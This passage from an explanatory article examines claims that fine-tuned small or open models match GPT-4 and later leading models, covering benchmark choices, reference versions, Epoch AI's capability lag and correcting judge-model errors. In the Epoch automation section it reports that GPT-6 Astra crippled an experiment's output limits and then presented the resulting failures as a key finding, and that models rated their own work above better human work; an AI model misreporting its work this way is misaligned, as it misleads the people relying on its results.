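| Writing news headlines | 44.1 | 17.5 | +26.6 |
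| Labelling Reuters articles by topic | 47.9 | 1.4 | +46.5 |

Much of the average lead comes from the scoring method. Zhao and colleagues scored 12 of the tasks with ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. The fine-tuned models lead by an average of 19 points on these 12 tasks and by 3.6 points on the other 19. GPT-4 can write a good headline and still score badly because its words differ from the editor's. On the Reuters task, no model scored above 3% without fine-tuning, so the models probably had trouble matching the dataset's particular labels rather than understanding the news. Matching those labels is still valuable to a customer whose software expects them.

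GPT-4's 37.3% in school mathematics is also far below what it could do. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives 92.0% on the same benchmark, with five worked examples and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI had, however, included some of the benchmark's training problems in GPT-4's training. To keep conditions identical, Zhao and colleagues gave every model at most one example and didn't ask for reasoning. But the small models had already trained on thousands of problems in that format. With the 92.0% score, the small models would trail GPT-4 by 35 points on this task instead of leading by 20, and their average lead over all 31 tasks would fall from 9.5 points to 7.7.

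### An academic test with one cheap GPU

Wolfe, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Laboratory-Scale AI* (2024), asked whether a laboratory or public agency with little money could replace GPT-4 Turbo. The team, mostly from the University of Washington, fine-tuned three open 7-billion-parameter models on a graphics processor rented for 32 cents an hour. They also paid OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-3.5. The table gives GPT-4 Turbo's best result from prompts with zero to three examples.

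| Task | Best open model, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking climate claims against evidence (accuracy) | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Deciding whether two public records match (accuracy) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Summarising talks between doctor and patient (similarity to a reference) | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Detecting toxic comments (accuracy) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
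| Answering questions about scientific papers (F1) | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

F1 combines the share of a model's output that is correct with the share of the correct answer that it returns. Fine-tuned Mistral-7B did best at fact-checking. Before fine-tuning, it had scored 0.59 with three examples in its prompt. Its lead over GPT-4 Turbo is about the size of the margin of error for 1,535 test questions, so it is safer to call it "as good as" GPT-4 Turbo than "better". Fine-tuning cost about $3.50. Running the test questions then cost 29 cents, compared with at least $2.60 for GPT-4 Turbo, but Mistral-7B took about three times as long.

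GPT-4 Turbo kept a clear lead on the last two tasks. One was detecting toxic comments. Half of the test comments were toxic, so guessing would get about half of them right, and the open models did hardly better. LoRA Land's best model beat GPT-4 at a similar task, but it was trained on about 40,000 examples, while Wolfe's team had 800. The amount of data probably explains the difference, though the two tests also used different comments. Other tasks needed much less data. With 240 example summaries, an open model came within 0.02 of its best score.

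### Together AI's 90%

Together AI's headline about reaching 90% of GPT-4's performance is based on a test of 1,000 mathematics problems. The company fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 207,000 problems from a public collection and held back the test problems from the same collection. Fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy from 47% to 65%. The comparison model, GPT-4o, is newer than the original GPT-4 and scored 71%, so the fine-tuned model reached just under 92% of GPT-4o's score.

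The fine-tuned model made 35 mistakes per 100 problems, 21% more than GPT-4o's 29. The untuned model already reached 66% of GPT-4o's accuracy. Fine-tuning raised that to 90%, closing three quarters of the gap, for less than $100.

The grading is weaker than it needed to be. Together AI used the larger Llama-3-70B as the judge, although that model was also being tested and scored only 64%. Together AI says in its post that it used a model as the judge because this was straightforward, and that more deterministic methods exist. The fine-tuned model's one-point lead over Llama-3-70B is well within the margin of error.

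### How much help did the reference model get?

A small model's result depends on the work that goes into fine-tuning it, and researchers seldom put as much work into the model they compare it with. Wolfe's team couldn't include a fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo because OpenAI offered that only through an experimental programme. But fine-tuning raised GPT-3.5's fact-checking score from at most 0.52 to 0.73, and the fine-tuned model beat GPT-4 Turbo on the scientific papers. GPT-4 Turbo would probably have gained from the same training. The published comparison is the right one for a buyer who can't get or can't afford a fine-tuned GPT-4, but it isn't evidence that the small model has equal ability.

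The prompt can matter even more. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* (2026), researchers at the hedge fund Bridgewater tested leading models on six document tasks, such as deciding whether a news article matters to a senior investor. With a prompt that only stated the task, versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini averaged about 50% accuracy. After investors wrote detailed instructions and reframed some of the tasks, the best of the leading models, which Hedge Fund Alpha's *Bridgewater Teams Up With Ex-OpenAI CEO To Build AI* identifies as GPT-5.5, reached 78.2%. The researchers' own fine-tuned model reached 84.7%.

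Bridgewater and Thinking Machines reported that their fine-tuned model made 29.8% fewer mistakes than models given the good prompt. That is a much fairer comparison than the lead of about 35 points over models given the simple prompt, which they could have advertised instead. The result still comes from the companies' own internal evaluation, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out, and Thinking Machines sells the tool that Bridgewater used. The fine-tuned model was an open Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, so it wasn't small, although it cost about a fourteenth as much to run as the leading models.

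### The coding claims of August 2023

The result can also depend on an old score for the reference model. In August 2023, Meta released Code Llama, an open model for programming, and within days two groups announced fine-tuned versions that beat GPT-4's score of 67% on HumanEval, which has 164 problems. Phind, a start-up, reported 67.6% and 69.5% for its two models, so the first led GPT-4 by a single problem. WizardLM's *WizardCoder* scored 73.2%.

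The 67% came from OpenAI's report of March 2023. WizardLM had also tested GPT-4 through the API in late August and got 82%, according to The Decoder's *Fine-tuned Meta Code Llama outperforms GPT-4 in key benchmark*. WizardCoder therefore scored 109% of GPT-4's March result and 89% of its August one. WizardLM labeled the 67% with its date and described its model as second on the benchmark, but for GPT-3.5 it used its own new score of 72.5% instead of the 48.1% in OpenAI's report. On 30 August, Tech Newsday's *Open source models race to beat GPT-4 on coding tasks* (2023) pointed out the problem with the GPT-4 score.

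GPT-4 may not have improved as much as these scores suggest. A table that WizardLM added in January 2024 lists GPT-4 at 88.4% in May 2023. OpenAI's GPT-4 versions from that year include one dated March and one dated June, so the May test presumably used the March version. If so, the extra 21 points came from a better prompt or a different way of extracting the code from the answers. On HumanEval+, a stricter version of the test, the same table lists GPT-4 at 76.8% and WizardCoder at 64.6%.

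Large companies have also used old reference scores. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), Chan describes how Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with GPT-4's scores from its launch a year earlier. On HumanEval, for example, Opus scored 84.9% and GPT-4 67%. Opus scored lower than the GPT-4 Turbo of the time on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had results. Chan doesn't assume deception, because OpenAI often updated its models without publishing new scores.

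The choice of GPT-4 version affects the percentage more on some tests than on others. *ChatGLM* (2024) claims that the Chinese model GLM-4 reaches 96.3% of the March 2023 GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU. Using the April 2024 GPT-4 Turbo as the reference would hardly change this figure, since it scored 86.7 and the original scored 86.4. On competition mathematics, the newer version scored 73.4 and the original 52.9, so the same switch would cut any model's percentage by more than a quarter.

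### Small models against the leading models of 2026

Small fine-tuned models beat models much newer than GPT-4 on some tasks. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (Christou and Tsoumakas, 2026) tested relation extraction, in which a model reads a sentence and picks the relation between two things from a fixed list, such as "was born in" or "works for". A fine-tuned Qwen model with only 0.5 billion parameters had an average F1 score of 0.83 over seven datasets. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.69 on the same datasets, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.66.

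The small model had two worked examples in its prompt, while the two large ones had none. A 0.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned and tested without examples scored 0.71, barely ahead of GPT-5.4. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model still scored 0.82 this way, so the examples don't explain the whole lead. Christou and Tsoumakas didn't test how much examples would help the large models, and they ran GPT-5.4 without reasoning, its default setting. They attribute the small models' advantage to training on the task, and note that RoBERTa, a much older type of model, also beat both large models after training on it.

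In another recent study, whether a small fine-tuned model came out ahead depended on which model it was compared with. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, had models identify which mental health forum Reddit posts came from. On posts from the anxiety forum, a fine-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 0.812, which is 101% of GPT-5.6 Luna's 0.806 and 96% of Claude Sonnet 5's 0.846. GPT-5.6 Luna lost points for failing to give a valid label on 15% of posts.

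The small model's score depended partly on posts that named the condition. About 69% of posts from the anxiety forum contain "anxiety" or a related word. When Huynh and Pham deleted the names of the conditions from all posts, the Qwen model fell to 0.559 and GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.720, so Qwen's score dropped from 101% of Luna's to 78%. They suggest that fine-tuning taught the model to rely on these words, though their experiment can't confirm it. A tool for spotting people who haven't yet named their condition would have to work without these words, and the original test didn't measure that.

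### Which tasks suit a small model?

Small models do best when the task is narrow and the possible answers are few and fixed. In LoRA Land, they did well at classification and badly at programming and MMLU, where each question can require different knowledge. Zhao and colleagues also tried to predict the models' lead over GPT-4 from features such as the length and variety of the texts. Their regression was off by about 9 points on a typical task, while the leads themselves had a standard deviation of 18 points. The regression had some predictive power, but one with 14 features and 31 tasks can easily fit chance patterns. The number of training examples did not correlate significantly with success.

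A small fine-tuned model is also more likely to match GPT-4 when the right answer depends on a convention that a general model can't know. Bridgewater's investors could recognise a relevant article more easily than they could explain their choice, and the fine-tuned model learned from their decisions. Models trained on labels from non-experts performed poorly. Size seems to matter less once a task is this specific. Christou and Tsoumakas got no improvement on the seven datasets from a Qwen model six times as large.

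Many steps that AI agents perform fit this description, such as choosing a tool and filling in its settings in a fixed format. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a chip for running small models, cites an estimate that small models could take over 40% to 70% of the calls to large models in three open agent systems. The designer of such a chip has reason to favor this estimate.

### What does fine-tuning cost on other tasks?

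A model can get worse at other tasks as it learns a new one, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model that learned to write FORM, a language for symbolic algebra, lost 2.6 points on MMLU, 1.5 in school mathematics and 0.6 in Python. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) reports larger losses after training on clinical guidelines. The average score on five unrelated benchmarks fell by up to 4.7 points when training changed all the weights, and by 6.0 with LoRA. With LoRA, the model's score for following instructions fell by 11 to 14 points.

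The second result is surprising, because the FORM paper credits a variant of LoRA with preventing forgetting. The two projects used different models and data, so neither result is a general rule. One clear advantage of an adapter, as *ReasonCACHE* (2026) points out, is that removing it restores the original model exactly. Predibase ran 25 adapters on a single graphics processor and loaded whichever one a request needed. Forgetting matters little in such a system, as long as each request reaches the right adapter. But the system is a collection of specialized models, so LoRA Land's average score doesn't describe any single model that could replace GPT-4.

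Wolfe and colleagues found little forgetting when they tested each fine-tuned Llama model on the team's other tasks. The fact-checking model improved at matching records, from 0.77 to 0.85. These tasks all involve reading a short text and answering in a set form, so the test provides little evidence about writing or programming.

Fine-tuning can also change how often a model declines questions it can't answer. Wolfe's team asked questions about scientific papers without supplying the papers, so the correct response was always to decline. After fine-tuning, the rate of declining fell from 70% to 38% for Mistral-7B and from 93% to 53% for GPT-3.5, but rose from 0% to 99% for the Llama model. All three models' scores for answering questions improved, so a user who looked only at those scores would have missed that two of the models had become worse at declining.

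## How are models compared now, and what should a reader ask of a relative claim?

GPT-4 is no longer the model to beat. Open-weight models passed the 2023 versions long ago, and developers now compare new ones with the latest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The change is easiest to date with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, calculates from models' results on many benchmarks. These are some of the scores it published in May 2026:

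| Model | Release | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, original version | March 2023 | 126.0 | 121.5–134.0 |
| GPT-4, June version | June 2023 | 121.8 | 119.1–125.7 |
| Llama 2 70B (open) | July 2023 | 113.1 | 109.1–116.8 |
| Llama 3 70B (open) | April 2024 | 122.7 | 120.5–126.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | July 2024 | 129.1 | 126.5–133.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (open) | December 2024 | 127.5 | 124.7–132.6 |
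| Gemma 3 27B (open) | March 2025 | 131.1 | 127.5–136.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 (open) | April 2026 | 151.6 | 148.4–159.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159.4 | 155.8–167.5 |

Open-weight models had caught up with the June version of GPT-4 by April 2024, and with the original by July 2024 at the latest, 16 months after its release. These dates are approximate because the score ranges overlap. Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, is smaller than the 33-billion-parameter Guanaco of 2023 but scores five points higher than the original GPT-4.

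Fine-tuning probably explains only part of this progress. Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size, and Meta fine-tuned both for chat, but the newer model scores 14 points higher. By Epoch's estimates, Meta used about 8.5 times as much computation to train it. Meta's fine-tuning no doubt improved too, but a good part of the gain must come from a better base model.

The best closed models have improved much more. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index by October 2026.

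### The gap in months

Like an Elo rating, Epoch's index has no true zero, so dividing one score by another doesn't give a meaningful percentage. Dividing the scores in the table would put Kimi K2.6 at 95% of GPT-5.5 Pro, but it would also put the GPT-4 of March 2023 at 79% and Llama 2 70B at 71%, which is absurd given how far both are behind GPT-5.5 Pro. The percentages also depend on how the scale was set. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130.00 and GPT-5 exactly 150.00, so Epoch evidently fixed the scale at those two models. If it had given them scores of 30 and 50 instead, Kimi K2.6 would be at 87%.

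Epoch reports the gap between open-weight and closed models as a lag in time. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. The lag is the time since that date. To test this, Epoch recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores. If the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the resamples, Epoch counted it as having plausibly caught up.

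The average lag was four months, or six if the open model must score strictly higher than the closed one. For example, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, which beats GPT-5 Pro (150.2, released in October 2025) but not Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, released on 18 November). Under the strict rule, it was therefore five months behind Gemini 3 Pro when Moonshot released it on 20 April. The lag then grows daily until a better open model appears.

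Under the strict rule, the lag depends only on the order of the models and their release dates, so stretching the scale or moving its zero doesn't change it. A lag is also easier to use than a percentage. Someone who was satisfied with last autumn's best closed model can expect an open model to do roughly as well now.

The same lag in months means a larger gap in scores on a test where the closed models are improving faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page reports that the top score on its test of reasoning about furniture assembly rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, and that open models trailed by about seven months. If progress had been even, seven months would equal about 36 points, and the best open model would have scored about 44%, or 55% of the leading score.

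A lag also doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a particular purpose. In October 2026, Epoch placed the best open model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind the closed ones. Epoch researchers still got it to write working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, based on security fixes that had not yet reached users. A network defender needs to know about that ability, however far ahead the closed models are.

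### Is the gap growing?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the lag had averaged three months since January 2023. The increase to four months is small, and the index changes as new results come in. Epoch AI described the 2025 gap as about 7 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but those two models are only 2.7 points apart in the May 2026 table. The 7-point gap from 2025 and the 8-point gap from 2026 should therefore not be compared as if they were on the same scale.

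Estimates for particular abilities vary. The UK government's AI Security Institute put the best open models four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. That is probably the nearest modern equivalent of the claims about Vicuna and its relatives, though it describes the small models as behind.

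The overall lag may be longer than four months. Epoch points out that companies with closed models don't always release their most capable ones, and that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on eight private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on nine public ones. Tuning may not explain the whole difference, because private and public benchmarks may also measure different abilities.

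### One pair of models, three percentages

Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data to AI developers, extended a public benchmark of office work in 44 occupations with its own tasks, which it keeps private. On the public benchmark, Grok 4.6 scored 86.0% and Claude Fable 5 scored 78.6%, so Grok's score was 109% of Fable's. On Mercor's extended version, Grok scored 61.8% and Fable scored 65.3%, so Grok's score was 95% of Fable's. Of the five models for which Mercor lists both results, Fable 5 ranked last on the public benchmark and first on the extended one.

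All five scores fell, so Mercor's tasks may be harder. But harder tasks wouldn't necessarily reverse the order, and tuning for the public tasks is a reasonable explanation for the reversal. Mercor does have a commercial interest in persuading people that public tests are unreliable.

The Remote Labor Index tests models on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with one that a paid professional produced, and a model's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best score was 2.5% when the test came out, and Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%.

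Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 have results on all three tests:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 as a share of Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public office tasks | 84.5% | 78.6% | 108% |
| Mercor's extended version | 58.9% | 65.3% | 90% |
| Remote Labor Index | 8.3% | 15.8% | 53% |

A marketing department could choose any of the three. Differences in set-up may explain some of the spread, but the Remote Labor Index also has a much stricter pass mark. When most attempts fail, a somewhat better model can easily succeed twice as often.

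Parity on the Remote Labor Index is below 100%, as it is for other win rates. A second professional of equal skill would score somewhere above 50%, depending on how often the evaluators saw no difference.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch has also tested models on its employees' own tasks, such as designing a graphic, planning a research project or drafting a short article. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). For each task, the researchers listed in a rubric the requirements that an employee's work would have to meet. A model's score is the share of those requirements it met, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

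Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each. Hong and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation, because they may have met the easier requirements. An experiment can also be mostly sound and still reach a worthless conclusion. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

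The average also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Epoch removed because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Removing it is sensible for a test of what remains to be automated, but dropping tasks that models have mastered makes their progress look slower.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November on newer versions of both models and four others. None met the standard for employees on any task. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but when people marked the work by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. A claim that the two are equal would be true of the index, but on Epoch's own work GPT-6.2 Astra reached 79% of Fable 5.2's score.

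The models also rated their own output above better work by people. If Epoch had used their ratings, it might have concluded that the models had already surpassed its staff.

This is one organisation's work, and it used only about a dozen tasks, so two or three could produce much of a 17-point gap. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) got the opposite order from 206 tasks in fields including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although they considered it bad at software engineering. An overall score also hid a similar split between the previous versions. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 in software engineering, according to Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

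The tests behind such scores also need checking. Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It verified one, found three to be flawed, and couldn't get enough information to judge the other four.

### Correcting a judge's errors

Having people mark every answer is slow. It is faster to have a judge model mark all the answers and people mark a small sample, then use the sample to estimate how often the judge is wrong and correct its results. Epidemiologists correct for an imperfect medical test in the same way when they estimate how common a disease is.

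Let $q$ be the true share of good answers, $a$ the share of good answers that the judge accepts, and $b$ the share of bad answers that it rejects. The judge passes most of the good answers and some of the bad ones, so the share it passes is

$$p = a\,q + (1-b)(1-q)$$

Solving for $q$ gives

$$q = \frac{p + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

Suppose that the judge passes 80% of a model's answers, and that the human-marked sample shows it accepting 95% of good answers and rejecting 60% of bad ones. The true share is then

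$$q = \frac{0.80 + 0.60 - 1}{0.95 + 0.60 - 1} = \frac{0.40}{0.55} = 73\%$$

Out of 1,000 answers, about 727 are good, and the judge passes 691 of them. It also passes 109 of the 273 bad ones, for a total of 800 passes.

The correction also changes relative claims. If the judge passes 84% of the reference model's answers, the small model seems to reach 80 ÷ 84, or 95%, of the reference. With the same error rates, the reference model's true share is 80%, so the small model reaches 91%. A lenient judge makes models look closer together because it passes some of each model's bad answers.

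The judge may also accept bad answers from one model more often than from the other. An imitation model that has learned a confident style could benefit from this. If the judge rejects only 50% of the small model's bad answers, the model's true share of good answers falls to 67%, which is 83% of the reference. The human-marked sample therefore has to include answers from both models, with the judge's error rates calculated separately for each.

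### How large a sample?

A small sample can leave the corrected figure very uncertain. Suppose the judge marks 1,000 answers and people mark 100 of them, chosen at random. Only about 27 of those 100 will be bad, so the 60% rejection rate has a margin of error of roughly 18 points. With the other uncertainties included, the corrected 73% has a margin of about 12 points. The 100 human marks alone would give a margin of 9, so here the correction is less precise than ignoring the judge.

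There is a better way to use the same sample. The researcher sorts the 100 answers by the judge's verdict and counts how many in each group people consider good. In this example, that would be about 86% of the answers that the judge passed and 18% of those it failed. Applying these shares to all 1,000 answers gives

$$0.80 \times 0.864 + 0.20 \times 0.182 = 73\%$$

with a margin of about 7 points. To get that margin without a judge, people would have to mark about 150 answers. A thousand verdicts from this judge are therefore worth about 50 additional human marks, which is useful but hardly a replacement for people. A more accurate judge would save more.

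Even with 400 human-judged comparisons in Soumik, each judge's rate of agreement with people had a margin of error of about five points. Telling 95% of a reference model's quality from 100% takes more human verdicts than most announcements are likely to have.

### When error rates don't carry over

The first formula works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new answers as on the test where they were measured. This assumption is risky, because Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentJudgeBench* that judges get worse as tasks get harder. The formula is most tempting when the error rates come from an earlier test, since nobody then has to mark anything new.

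Their judges marked plans in which an AI agent chooses software tools and the order in which to use them. The team had a verified correct plan for each request, so a program could calculate the right marks. They then rewrote each request to make it vaguer while leaving the correct plan unchanged. The judges' agreement with the program fell. On the hardest requests, when the judges couldn't see the correct plan, all six agreed with it between 77% and 82% of the time, whatever their size. (These figures measure how close the marks were on average, so they can't go directly into the formula above.)

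A judge might reject 60% of bad answers on easy tasks but only 45% on hard ones. If it passes 80% of answers on the hard tasks, the true share of good answers is 62.5%. Using the error rates from the easy tasks would give 73%, about ten points too high.

Verma and colleagues also tried to make the judges more accurate. Asking for step-by-step reasoning changed agreement by at most 0.3 points. Marking against a structured rubric added up to 6.5 points for one combination of judge and model, but less for another. Showing the judges the correct plan lowered agreement for two of the strongest, GPT-5.4 by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 3.9.

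The team invented its requests, and real ones may be difficult in other ways. The program is also an imperfect standard, agreeing with people on 92.7% of the marks in a check of 120 hard requests. Still, the human-marked sample should come from the same tasks and models as the claim.

### Seven questions for a relative claim

A page by yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, lists the scores of leading models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 17 June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 had 51 points and Claude Fable 5, the leading closed model, had 60. The scores are real, and a developer could turn them into the announcement "85% of the world's best model". These are the questions to ask about it:

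1. Which version of which model counts as 100%? Here it is Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic has since released two newer versions, so the claim was out of date within months. A phrase such as "on par with leading American systems", which is how Nextgov summarised Anysphere's claim for Composer 2, leaves this question open.

2. What did the developer divide by what? The 85% is a ratio of index points, so it isn't a win rate or a share of tasks completed. The index uses benchmarks that are hard for today's models, and adding easier ones would probably bring the two scores closer together.

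3. Who or what marked the answers? The index includes two sets of difficult academic questions and a test of work at a computer's command line. These have definite answers or automatic checks, so a pleasant style should earn little. If a judge model had compared essays, the reader would need to see how its verdicts matched people's.

4. Could the developer have tuned the model for the test? These benchmarks are well known, so the answer is yes, for both models. A result on tasks that neither developer had seen would be stronger evidence.

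5. How large is the margin of error? Rounding alone matters here. Scores shown as 51 and 60 could produce any ratio from 83% to 87%, before counting the chance error in the tests themselves.

6. Did both models get the same help? yaroslavvb used the same version of the index for every model, which is a good start. A buyer should also check how long each model was allowed to reason, and at what price.

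7. How often does the model succeed at the work in question? The 85% can't answer this. The lag is more helpful: GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which had reached that level 3.4 months earlier. Anyone who remembers how GPT-5.4 handled their work can make a fair guess about GLM-5.2.

A buyer can check that guess by giving both models 50 tasks from their own work and marking the results without knowing which model produced which. Each model's success rate will have a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, so the test can reveal a large difference but can't confirm a figure like 95%.
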